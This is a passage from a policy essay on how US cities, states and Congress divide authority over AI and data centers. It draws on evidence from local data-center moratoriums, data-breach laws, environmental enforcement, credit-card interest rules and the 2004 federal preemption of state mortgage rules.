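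### Local limits on data centers

Data centers fit the local-knowledge argument better than any other part of the AI industry. The effect of their noise depends on how close the nearest homes are, and the effect of their water use depends on the local supply. Cities and counties have long used zoning to control what people build, and they already employ staff to do it.

By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had banned or paused new data centers, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Other counts differ because they measure different things. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, from August, cites more than 530 local laws, but these include restrictions short of a ban or pause. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), also from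 August, cites only "more than 100" local governments. About 500 is probably the best estimate for bans and pauses together. An earlier count by the news outlet Heatmap found just over 60 places with a moratorium or restriction, so the number has grown quickly.

The strictest of these rules ban data centers permanently. In June 2026, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed what the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) describes as the country's first voter-approved permanent ban. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans that Californian communities had passed or proposed since that month.

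Other places remain open to approving data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, is one of several counties that now require a special permit for data centers instead of approving them automatically, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*. Such permits can involve noise studies and public hearings, which give officials information before they decide. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits in return for one project (Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026)).

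A temporary pause can also give a local government time to learn. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that officials increasingly adopt these pauses before a company has proposed a project, and use the time to write rules on land, water and electricity.

These rules have delayed little construction so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined more than 300 local moratoriums and expected them to delay only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The three would use about 2.3 gigawatts of power, out of 21 gigawatts planned in the areas with moratoriums. The other projects avoided delay because the moratorium did not cover the site, did not affect the permits the project needed, or was not in force at the relevant time. A pause on new applications, for example, does not affect a project that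 already has its permits.

The estimate leaves out a pause by Texas's state environmental agency. It also provides little information about projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. The bans' locations limit their effect. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while most new facilities are going to rural ones.

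Some local governments are unsure whether they have the legal authority to pause construction. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause it after hearing doubts about their authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

### How states displace city rules

States can override city rules one subject at a time. Many states that allow self-driving cars have passed laws that stop cities from regulating them. Texas did so in 2017, before robotaxis were common there.

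Austin's school district later showed that local officials can identify a danger they have no legal power to stop. In the fall of 2025, cameras on the district's buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The district counted at least 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when buses were running. Waymo refused, and the district could not force it to. But federal safety regulators, who had the authority to act, were already investigating, and in December Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem nationwide. The district reported further violations after Waymo's first attempts at a fix, so children there remained at some risk in the meantime.

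States can also override cities on many subjects at once. The Texas Regulatory Consistency Act of 2023 covers eight of the state's legal codes, including those on business, labor, insurance and property. A city or county may not regulate in a field that one of these codes occupies unless a state law expressly allows it. Anyone injured by a local rule can sue to block it, and trade associations can sue on behalf of their members.

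Before the 2023 act, a court would uphold the ordinances of larger Texas cities, which have home rule, unless the legislature had clearly removed the subject from their control. Now a city has to find a state law that gives it permission. The act does not define how wide the fields it covers are, so a city may not know whether its rule is valid until someone sues.

If Austin required landlords to tell tenants when software had recommended their rent, landlords could argue that the state's property code already occupies the field of rental housing, even if the code doesn't mention software. If the software used AI, they could also rely on TRAIGA, the state's 2025 AI law, which separately overrides city rules on using AI.

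Houston and other cities challenged the 2023 act. A judge in Austin declared it unconstitutional that August, but in July 2025 an appeals court dismissed the case because the cities had no standing to sue the state. The court did not decide whether the act was valid.

Not all states are taking power from local governments. Pennsylvania now requires local consent before the state issues permits for a data center, as McGuireWoods notes. New York has imposed a statewide pause on the largest data centers. The pause restricts companies more than most local rules do, but it also prevents towns that want one of these data centers from approving it.

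### Whether states apply their argument to their own cities

State officials often oppose federal preemption, arguing that they are closer to their residents and can respond faster. Cities are even closer to residents, yet California, Illinois and Texas all restrict cities in their AI laws.

States can defend their authority over cities on legal grounds, because under the Constitution states have powers of their own, while cities get theirs from the state. But this legal difference doesn't show that states have better information than cities. A state official who argues that government works best when it is close to the people therefore needs some other reason for keeping power from cities.

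Governor Newsom has opposed federal attempts to displace California's AI laws, but by signing SB 53 he overrode recent city rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California has a fairly good reason for overriding them, because San Francisco has no special knowledge of engineered viruses and the state gave developers a rule to follow in place of any city rules. Congress could make the same argument to California if it passed a strong federal law on those risks. California can consistently object to a moratorium that replaces its law with nothing, but local knowledge gives it little basis for objecting to a good federal replacement.

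The Texas act of 2023 is harder to defend on these grounds. Its supporters complained that companies faced a patchwork of local rules, the same complaint that supporters of federal preemption make about state rules. Like the federal moratorium proposed in 2025, the act can block a local rule without replacing it with a similar one. A Texas official who supports the act and opposes a federal moratorium cannot use local knowledge to justify both positions.

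In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis has applied the argument selectively. He opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, and in December 2025 he proposed protecting local governments' right to refuse data centers. But in 2024 he signed a law that stops cities and counties from requiring employers to protect outdoor workers from heat, although heat varies widely from place to place and local officials know it well. Many state officials seem to trust whichever level of government they expect to make the rules they want.

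### Weak capacity, capture and local vetoes

New York City, the largest city in the country, struggled to review 32 short audits, and a town with one part-time lawyer would do worse. The city has also struggled with its own use of AI. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reported that the city had only partly carried out recommendations the comptroller made in 2023. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes local governments as having limited capacity and often relying on informal, inconsistent ways of holding AI systems to account.

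Whether a city has enough expertise depends partly on what it tries to do. Measuring the noise outside a data center or banning its police from using a tool takes little expertise, but testing whether software discriminates takes a lot. A city can also borrow expertise, as New York could have done from its own technology office. If a state ran the tests and published the results, cities could enforce rules based on them without employing statisticians.

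Another objection is that a small government is easier for one group to control. James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic protects people better because it contains more competing interests, so any one of them is less likely to form a majority. A data center developer can offer a small county more tax revenue than the rest of its economy produces. In Pima County, Arizona, officials knew which company would use a proposed data center called Project Blue, but they had signed a confidentiality agreement and for a time could not tell residents.

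Existing businesses and workers can also capture a local government. In 2025 the Teamsters union, which represents drivers, backed a proposal in Boston that would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving car. The rule might have prevented some accidents, but it would have removed most of the reason for running robotaxis. State governments face the same pressures, and technology companies have more lobbyists in Sacramento than in most city halls. Moving a decision to the state changes which interests have the most influence but does not necessarily reduce their overall influence.

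Residents can also block a facility that would benefit a much larger area. Suppose a data center would cause $5 million of harm to the town that hosts it and bring $20 million of benefits to the region, including $1 million for the town. The region would gain $15 million overall, but the town would lose $4 million, so it refuses. If every town faces the same choice, nobody builds the data center.

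The developer can solve this problem by paying the town more than $4 million, as St. Louis's agreement suggests. Such an offer works somewhat like Hayek's prices, because the town can learn from it how much people elsewhere value the site. The town can then compare the offer with harms it understands better than anyone else. An outright ban like Monterey Park's rules out this kind of bargain.

Payments to a host town do not help people outside it who also bear costs. If a data center raises power bills across three counties, the town can accept the money while residents elsewhere pay the higher bills. Tucson faced a similar problem with Project Blue. Its council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site and supplying it with city water, but the developer went ahead on land outside the city limits. A regional or state decision could take the neighbors' costs into account,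 though it could also force a data center and its noise on a town that had refused it. Several states, including Michigan and Illinois, have limited local vetoes over wind and solar farms, and could do the same for data centers if local refusals began to stop more of them.

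## States as laboratories for AI policy

A state with no special knowledge of a problem can still learn about it by passing a law and observing the results. Other states can then use those results to decide whether to copy the law. Supporters of state AI laws often make this argument by calling states laboratories, a metaphor from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932).

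### Brandeis's dissent

A 1925 Oklahoma law required a license to make and sell ice, and let a state commission refuse one if existing companies met a town's needs. The New State Ice Company, which had a license, sued a man named Liebmann for selling ice in Oklahoma City without one. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann, holding that selling ice was an ordinary private business that the state could not close to newcomers in this way.

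Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. The country was in the Great Depression, which some people blamed on too much competition. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether they were right, but he thought the Court should let Oklahoma find out. He wrote that a single state could "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country."

Brandeis was criticizing judges who struck down economic laws under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, not Congress, and he wrote that both the states and the nation needed the power to experiment. His dissent therefore gives states no legal defense against preemption, though it may still give Congress a good policy reason to leave their laws alone.

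The ice case also shows how hard it can be to tell what effect a law has had. Brandeis cited evidence that ice service had improved since 1925. Liebmann's lawyers replied that the companies could have made the same improvements without the law. A comparison with a similar state that had no such law might have shown whether the law caused them. Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929 without that evidence.

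States work as laboratories only if four conditions hold:

- States try different rules.
- Someone measures the results.
- Legislatures revise their laws in response.
- The effects stay mostly within the state.

Brandeis assumed that a state law's effects stay within the state when he wrote that there was no risk to the rest of the country. Effects that cross state lines also make a law's results harder to measure. If Illinois passes a law on hiring software and the vendor improves its product everywhere, applicants in Ohio benefit too, so a comparison of the two states would show no difference even though the law worked.

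### Why states may experiment too little

A state that tries a new policy bears the consequences if it fails, while other states can copy it without taking that risk if it succeeds. The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman showed in 1980 that this weakens politicians' incentive to experiment. Wiseman and Owen add in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that officials also avoid experiments because they dislike risk.

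*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this free-riding. Suppose testing a policy costs a state 0.4 and has an even chance of producing an improvement worth 1. A state on its own would run the test, because the expected benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost.

Now suppose there are two identical states, and one is already running a test. A second test, run by the other state, helps that state only if it succeeds and the neighbor's fails, which has a probability of one in four. The expected benefit is 0.25, less than the test costs, so the second state waits. But the neighbor would copy a success too, so the second test would be worth 0.5 to the two states together, which is more than it costs, even though neither state has a reason to pay for it.

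The problem is smaller when states want different things, because a neighbor's policy suits them less well. Let m be a state's loss from using a policy designed for its neighbor. A state that ran its own test avoids that loss if both tests succeed. The second test is now worth 0.25 + 0.25m to the state that runs it, so both states experiment if m is at least 0.6.

If m is somewhat lower than that, the model predicts that each state will deliberately choose a policy that suits its neighbor less well, even though it also suits its own residents less well. This makes copying less attractive and pushes the neighbor to run its own test. Both states would be better off if they agreed to stop doing this, and better still if each moved its policy slightly toward the other's, so that a success would be more useful to both.

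Callander and Harstad find that a central government can help by later imposing one state's policy on all of them. States then compete to have their policy chosen, so they have a reason to design policies that other states can accept. They also have more reason to experiment, if each experiment is more likely to fail than succeed. But some states end up with a policy that suits them poorly. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander said that such central guidance was "not usurping the power of the states."

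In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) also conclude that decentralized governments experiment too little, but find that centralized ones usually experiment too much. Free-riding among states therefore does not by itself show that Congress would do better.

These models leave out some rewards of going first, such as national attention. California made no obvious effort to write a frontier AI law that would be hard to copy. The models also assume that everyone can see whether an experiment succeeded, which is rarely true of AI laws.

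### What researchers learned from data-breach laws

Data breach laws show that differences between states can produce useful evidence. These laws require companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal information. California's law came first, in 2003, and 44 more states had followed by the end of 2009. Supporters hoped that warned customers would protect themselves and that companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment.

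Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, tested whether the laws worked. They used identity theft complaints to the FTC from each of the fifty states in six-month periods from 2002 to 2009, a total of 800 observations. They compared the change in a state's complaints after its law began with the change over the same period in states without a law. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between states and of national trends. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

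The comparison would be misleading if states had passed the laws because identity theft was rising there. The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft had acted sooner. The legislative process seems to have been fairly random. One sponsor of California's law said it passed partly because of "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures." Such accidents make it easier to separate a law's effect from its causes.

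The study estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues had put the figure at 5.7%. Both estimates are uncertain, because many victims never complain to the FTC and many do not know how the thief got their information. The estimates may also be too low, because a national company that improved its security in response to California's law would have protected customers in other states too, making the laws' effect harder to see.

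Differences in the laws' wording later allowed a more useful comparison. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2022) found that requiring companies only to tell consumers about breaches had little effect on reports of identity theft. Laws that also required companies to tell state regulators reduced those reports by about 10%, while laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased them by 4%. A legislature could use these results to write a better law, and nobody could have produced them if every state had used the same text from the start.

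But states had copied one another without knowing whether the laws worked. Romanosky and colleagues published their study, the first they knew of, eight years after California's law took effect, when at least 45 states already had a law. By the time of Kesari's study, all fifty did.

### Whether anyone has measured a state AI law

No published study seems to have shown whether a state AI law reduced the harm it was meant to prevent. Most of these laws are very new, and researchers have so far mainly studied whether companies comply with them.

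Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated election content or require a label on it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), the study closest to the data-breach research, used detection software to look for AI-generated text and images from 12,977 candidates. It then compared candidates in a state before and after its law took effect with candidates in other states in the same year.

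Gueorguieva and colleagues found no clear overall difference in how much AI content candidates used, whether or not a state law applied to them. Candidates for federal office used slightly less when a law applied, but candidates for state and city office did not. They warn that even the federal result does not show that the laws changed anyone's behavior.

The results depend on the method. In another calculation from the same study, which adjusted for fewer of the lasting differences between states, candidates in states with a labeling law used about 6% more AI content than those in states with no law, and candidates in states with a ban used about 15% more. The laws probably did not cause this. States where campaigns already used a lot of AI may have been more likely to pass them.

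The study also measured more than the laws regulate. A candidate who uses a chatbot to polish a policy page is not deceiving anyone, so even a law that stopped every deceptive fake might barely change the total. The laws may still have a compliance problem. The researchers checked 505 posts on X with images that their software had identified as AI-generated, and none had a label, although most of the images may not have needed one.

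*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined the first summaries of training data that companies published under California's AB 2013. Anthropic's was the most detailed, while OpenAI's and Google's were vague. The paper concluded that none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the companies' explanations of the changes. Where companies gave explanations, they failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes. The share was 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those completed afterward.

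This does not show that SB 53 failed or made things worse, because the comparison covers only three revisions before the law and five after it, AI models did much of the coding, and other things changed at the same time, including European rules. A comparison group is also hard to find because a developer normally publishes one framework for the whole world, and California's law affects that framework everywhere. However, Zhu identifies a possible weakness in the law. It requires developers to explain why they changed a framework but not to list each change, and another state could require that list.

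It is even harder to measure whether the frontier laws prevent catastrophes, because California might go decades without a catastrophe even if it had no law. Researchers will have to use indirect measures, such as whether developers keep their promises and how quickly they report smaller incidents.

### How the frontier laws spread

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes that replaced much of the bill with California's wording and removed its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that New York enacted the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. SB 53 had not taken effect by then, so New York could not have learned from its results.

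Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, when California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months, too short a time to produce much evidence about its effects. Illinois kept most of California's text but added a yearly audit.

States can also learn from one another before a law's results are known. California showed that a frontier AI law could win a governor's signature after an earlier bill had failed. The law's text also gave other states definitions that developers had already studied. Romanosky and colleagues describe older research on how state laws spread, which found that legislators worry less about a new idea's risks once they can point to a state that has adopted it. This probably explains the spread of frontier AI laws better than evidence about safety does.

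Callander and Harstad note that it is often hard to tell whether one government copied another or reached the same conclusion independently. In this case, the shared wording makes copying clear. The three states may also have had similar reasons to act, since leading AI models became much more capable during that period.

Some of the similarity was deliberate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Governor Newsom had convened, advised the state to align new transparency rules, where appropriate, with existing ones elsewhere so that companies would not have to do the same work twice. New York's changes had a similar effect.

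The similarity of the frontier laws weakens both the complaint about a patchwork and the claim that states are laboratories. If three states have nearly the same law, companies have less extra work, but researchers have less to compare. New York spared developers a separate rule when it dropped its ban on risky releases, but nobody will find out whether the ban would have worked. Defenders of state AI laws often say both that the laws are similar and that states are experimenting. Both can be true of different laws, but on any one subject, greater similarity usually means less experimentation.

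Illinois's audit requirement is the clearest new experiment among the frontier AI laws, but its effects will be hard to evaluate. The audits begin in 2028 and will apply to the few developers that sell in every state, so officials won't be able to compare audited products in Illinois with unaudited ones in a state like Indiana. They will be able to compare developers' practices before and after the first audits.

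States have tried a range of rules for chatbots. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* notes that Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots built into other platforms, which earlier proposals had left out. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when users mention self-harm. In another state, one bill treated some decisions about training a chatbot as a felony, while a law from the same session only ordered a study. These differences create more work for companies, but they could also show which rules protect children, unless operators apply the strictest rule everywhere.

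### The objection that laws are not experiments

Frazier supports state experiments with how people use AI but argues that most state laws do not qualify as experiments. A proper experiment has a clear problem, a hypothesis, and a plan to collect and analyze data. Few state AI laws have these, and few have a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. He writes that laws are hard to repeal. He considers SB 53 an exception because it requires the state to review its definitions regularly.

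He also worries that some mistakes will be hard to undo. A burdensome early law could drive out small competitors, and the remaining companies would have less reason to develop products that threatened their own business. Repealing the law later would not bring back the companies that had closed.

States have changed their AI laws, but seldom because of measured results. Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination before the original took effect. Partly in response to a teenager's death, California passed stricter chatbot rules in 2026, less than a year after its first ones began. New York City came closer to acting on results when it agreed to improve enforcement of its hiring law after an audit found serious failures, but that evidence was about compliance, not about whether the law reduced discrimination.

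Frazier's definition is stricter than researchers need. The data-breach laws, though not planned as experiments, produced useful evidence because they took effect at different times, contained different rules, and affected something the FTC was already counting. A legislature can make such research easier by requiring companies to report the right data from the day a law takes effect, or even from a year earlier.

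A sunset clause would help less with measurement, because it forces legislators to reconsider a law but doesn't by itself give them new information. A short deadline could prevent learning, since companies might make temporary changes and wait for the law to expire. Romanosky and colleagues needed eight years of data to estimate a fairly small effect. A better rule might require an independent evaluation before each renewal, with enough time between renewals to collect evidence.

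The same standard should apply to Congress. Frazier's own draft bill meets part of it, because its ban on state rules for AI development would last only three years. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date.

The main reply to Frazier's objection is that a moratorium would end the policy differences from which anyone could learn. If no state can regulate a use of AI, researchers cannot observe what a rule would have changed. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein values federalism partly because it lets governments try different approaches while the country disagrees about what AI policy should achieve, though he does not assume that states will choose well. The reply does not answer Frazier's point about poor data, but states can start collecting better data, whereas under a moratorium they would have no differences in policy to compare.

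The amount of knowledge lost to a moratorium would depend on which laws it covered. Suspending rules on training frontier models would lose fairly little, because researchers could not easily compare states. Those rules also fail Brandeis's condition that an experiment should not put other states at risk. Suspending rules on how people use AI would lose much more. California's and Texas's limits on health insurers' use of AI, for example, need not affect patients elsewhere. If states required insurers to report how often they denied care and how often patients won appeals, researchers could compare California and Texas with states that have no such law. The broad moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would probably have suspended both laws and prevented that comparison for ten years.

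## Whether states compete by weakening their rules

A year after praising state experiments in one dissent, Justice Brandeis wrote in another, *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), that states had loosened their laws on corporations to attract companies and the fees they paid: "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity." People now call this a race to the bottom. If states ran such a race over AI, each would adopt weaker rules than its residents wanted, for fear of losing companies to other states. A federal floor would then help states adopt the stricter rules they already wanted.

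### How a race to the bottom works

Suppose two states must each choose a strict or a lax rule. The table shows how well each state does, with higher numbers being better.

| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A is strict | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| State A is lax | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

State A does better with a lax rule whatever State B does. If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. B faces the same choice, so both states choose lax rules and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

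These numbers combine the value of protection with the value of companies. Protection is worth 1 to each state (the difference between 3 and 2). When only one state is lax, companies move there, which adds 2 to that state's total and subtracts 2 from the other's. The race happens because the companies a state attracts are worth more to it than the protection it gives up. If the companies were worth only 0.5, a state that relaxed its rule alone would get 2.5 instead of 3, and both states would stay strict.

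A race to the bottom therefore needs three conditions:

- Companies can move.
- They move because of the rule, and not for cheaper land or better engineers.
- State officials value the companies more than the protection.

Officials often can't tell whether a company would really leave. With the numbers above, a state should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 50% likely to be real, so companies have a reason to bluff. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) cites a similar account by the political scientist Kathryn Harrison, in which the result depends on how credible the threat is, how much the company's departure would hurt, and how much politicians would suffer for weakening the rule.

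### Revesz's objection

In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz challenged the idea that competition between states usually makes people worse off. He restated the argument in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997), pointing out that states in effect sell companies the right to locate there, and that the price is the cost of obeying the state's rules and paying its taxes. Most people think competition among ordinary sellers is good, so anyone who thinks it is bad among states should explain the difference.

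He relies on a model that Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, many states compete for investment, which can move freely, while workers stay where they are. Each state sets a tax on investment and a limit on pollution. More investment raises wages, but a state that attracts it with a looser pollution limit has dirtier air. Each state tightens its limit until the next step would cost workers more in wages than the cleaner air is worth to them. The wages they give up equal the output the whole country loses, so each state weighs the full cost of a tighter limit against its benefit and chooses the right one.

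The two-state table leads to a different answer because it assumes that one state draws companies away from the other. That state gains 2, but the country gains nothing from the move.

Revesz accepts that the model's result depends on its assumptions. If a state has to tax investment to pay for schools, it will set its pollution limit too loosely to attract extra investment for the revenue. If a state undercharges companies for public services, perhaps because politicians like to announce big projects, it has reason to set the limit too strictly. In another model he cites, where large producers have lower costs, rules can also be too lax or too strict. He concludes that there is no general case for federal minimum standards, since federal maximum standards would be just as useful in some situations.

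He also argues that a federal rule on one subject would not stop states from competing by weakening their rules. Suppose one state has lax pollution rules and strict worker safety rules, and another state has the reverse. If Congress makes both states adopt strict pollution rules, the first state becomes more expensive for companies and may loosen its safety rules to keep them. If Congress then sets safety rules too, states can compete through consumer law, injury law or taxes. Congress could end the competition only by taking over all of these subjects.

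This argument seems too pessimistic about federal rules. A state that can no longer offer weak chatbot rules might offer a tax break instead, but losing some revenue may do less harm than leaving children unprotected. Revesz is more convincing when he asks for evidence about each subject. AI development doesn't fit the Oates and Schwab model well, because a few companies with huge fixed costs dominate it and many of its harms cross state lines.

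In a 1996 reply to Revesz, Swire, another law professor, distinguished a race to laxity, in which states relax their rules to compete for companies, from a race to undesirability, in which the result is one their residents don't want. Residents may prefer the relaxed rules because they value the jobs. Most studies of competition between states measure only whether rules or enforcement became weaker.

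### Which AI rules a company can escape by moving

Most of the leading state AI laws apply based on where people use the product. If OpenAI moved from San Francisco to Austin, it would still have to follow California's chatbot law when serving Californians. To escape the law, it would have to stop serving California, which has about 12% of the country's population. The first condition for a race is therefore mostly unmet for these laws, whether a company offers one version nationwide or a different version in each state.

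Some duties depend on where a company's workers are. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and a developer that moved its safety team to another state might put those employees outside the law's protection. Leading developers would find such a move difficult because many of the engineers they want to hire live near San Francisco.

A company can avoid rules on physical sites much more easily. If a state restricts road tests of self-driving cars or taxes data centers heavily, a company can test or build elsewhere and still serve the state's residents.

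Companies have some choice over which state's liability law applies to them. A company can't avoid lawsuits over injured users just by moving its headquarters, as Megan Garcia's suit in Florida shows. But it can choose where to run a risky test, and that state's injury law will probably apply if something goes wrong. It can also choose where to incorporate, which determines when shareholders can sue its directors. In March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had left Delaware, the state made some of those shareholder suits harder to win. Many AI companies are Delaware corporations, but their users' rights to sue don't depend on Delaware law.

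### Competition over environmental enforcement

Environmental law has given researchers the most data on whether states undercut one another. States enforce many federal pollution laws, and some inspect and fine companies much more than others do. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax its enforcement when it was stricter than its competitors, but would not tighten it when it was laxer.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested whether states compete by weakening enforcement, using yearly data on how they enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States adjusted their enforcement in response to the states they competed with for investment. They did so even when it probably made them less attractive to companies, which the race-to-the-bottom theory does not predict. This pattern is as consistent with a race to the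 top as with a race to the bottom.

In his companion paper, Konisky checked whether there was a race among the states with the most to lose that this average did not show. He looked at states whose economies were small, slow-growing, dependent on polluting industries or full of companies that could easily move. He found modest evidence that states with small economies responded more to their competitors. The other three features did not help predict a race.

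Other researchers reached different results. In 2002, Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found that states responded to changes in pollution-control costs in stricter states but not in laxer ones, which suggests a race to the top. By contrast, Woods found in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) that states eased enforcement of surface mining rules when they were stricter than nearby competitors but didn't tighten it when they were laxer.

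The newest study, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, also supports the race theory. It covers 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution, and finds robust evidence of the lopsided pattern, which for mining was stronger under Republican presidents. Konisky had earlier doubted the theory, so this result deserves some weight, but his first study covered different subjects and years. Neither study shows whether residents were worse off overall.

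These states competed even though federal minimum standards applied to all of them. A federal floor for AI could have the same weakness if states enforced it, because a state could keep the rule but stop inspecting. Many states also forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread.

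### Credit cards after 1978

Credit cards are a clearer example of a race. Many states used to limit the interest lenders could charge. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal banking law let a national bank charge customers in other states the rate allowed in its home state. A Nebraska bank could therefore ignore Minnesota's lower limit when it lent to Minnesotans.

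Citibank was losing money on its cards at the time because New York capped the interest it could charge at 12% to 18%, depending on the customer's balance, while inflation pushed up what the bank paid to borrow. New York's legislature would not raise the cap. *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance, 1968–1991* (Vanatta, 2015) describes how the bank looked for a state that would let it charge more. St. Louis bankers blocked a move to Missouri, so Citibank turned to South Dakota.

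South Dakota's own banks were struggling with high interest rates, so the state had already decided to lift its limit on the rates lenders could charge before Citibank approached the governor in February 1980. But the state then passed a second law inviting out-of-state banks in. To protect local banks, the law allowed each newcomer only one office, in a place unlikely to attract local customers. Within a year of Citibank's announcement, Delaware passed a nearly identical law. By 1983, according to Vanatta, 44 states had loosened or lifted their limits.

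The Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988) reports that Delaware and South Dakota accounted for about half of the $72.4 billion national increase in banks' credit card loans from 1980 to 1987. Bank employment rose 75% in South Dakota and 347% in Delaware, compared with 7% nationally. Delaware's income tax revenue from banks rose from $2.4 million to $39.5 million.

States that kept their interest limits had mixed results. In Michigan, which kept a cap of 1.5% a month, three of the state's large banking companies set up card operations in other states, and bank employment fell by 4.2%. Wisconsin kept a cap of 18% a year, but its bank employment rose by 4.6%. Illinois removed its interest limit and still lost almost 2,000 bank jobs. Iowa lifted its cap in 1984 after at least one major bank suggested that it might move its card business.

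Credit cards met all three conditions for a race. Card companies could move easily because they needed little more than an office building and mail service, interest limits were their main reason to move, and small states badly wanted the jobs. High inflation would probably have led some states to loosen their limits anyway. The looser limits also helped some people who had struggled to get credit, though they often borrowed at high rates.

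The *Marquette* decision mattered so much because it let a bank apply its home state's rule to customers everywhere. State AI laws don't give AI companies that option. If Congress let an AI company follow only its home state's law, a small state could attract companies by offering weak rules, and people in other states would have to live with those rules.

### The 2004 order on mortgages

The federal government was the next to weaken lending rules. Starting with North Carolina in 1999, states passed laws against predatory mortgages. These laws restricted practices such as lending without checking that the borrower could repay, or charging a large penalty for early repayment. By January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had such laws.

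In Georgia, lenders put pressure on the state without moving elsewhere. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's said it would no longer rate securities containing Georgia mortgages, because investors might be liable under the state's new law. Several lenders stopped lending there, and Georgia weakened the law that March. AI companies could similarly threaten to withdraw a product from a state, though withdrawing would mean losing their customers there.

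In early 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage rules. Independent mortgage companies and state-chartered banks still had to follow them. The order allows a useful comparison because it changed the rules for some lenders but not others in the same state.

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) compared risky mortgages from the exempted banks with those from independent companies still subject to state law, before and after the order, in states with and without strong laws. In states with strong laws, the exempted banks' loans became riskier and more likely to default after the order. Among refinanced mortgages, default risk often rose faster for the banks' loans than for the independent companies' loans.

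*Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) found that the order also increased lending. In states with predatory-lending laws, it raised annual lending by at least 11% in counties where national banks had made the most loans, relative to counties where they had made the fewest. Missed payments were about 30% lower during the boom, probably because struggling borrowers could get new loans, so someone judging the order in 2006 might have called it a success. Missed payments then rose by a similar amount in the recession.

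Other lenders then made riskier loans too. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, a 2015 draft by Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, found that the exempted banks became about 14% more likely than other lenders to include early-repayment penalties. Lenders still subject to state law could not match those terms, so they offered other risky features that the laws allowed. They became 7% more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4% to 5% more likely to make interest-only loans, mainly where national banks had a large share of the market. A 2016 revision, *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, reports the same basic pattern, but its title and abstract no longer call it a race to the bottom.

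In this case the race was between lenders, and a federal agency started it. Two large banks, JPMorgan and HSBC, switched from state to national regulation in 2004. The order can't account for the whole mortgage crisis, because independent companies also made many bad loans while state laws still applied to them. But it shows that moving authority to the federal government can weaken a rule faster than competition between states does.

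### Uber's move to Arizona

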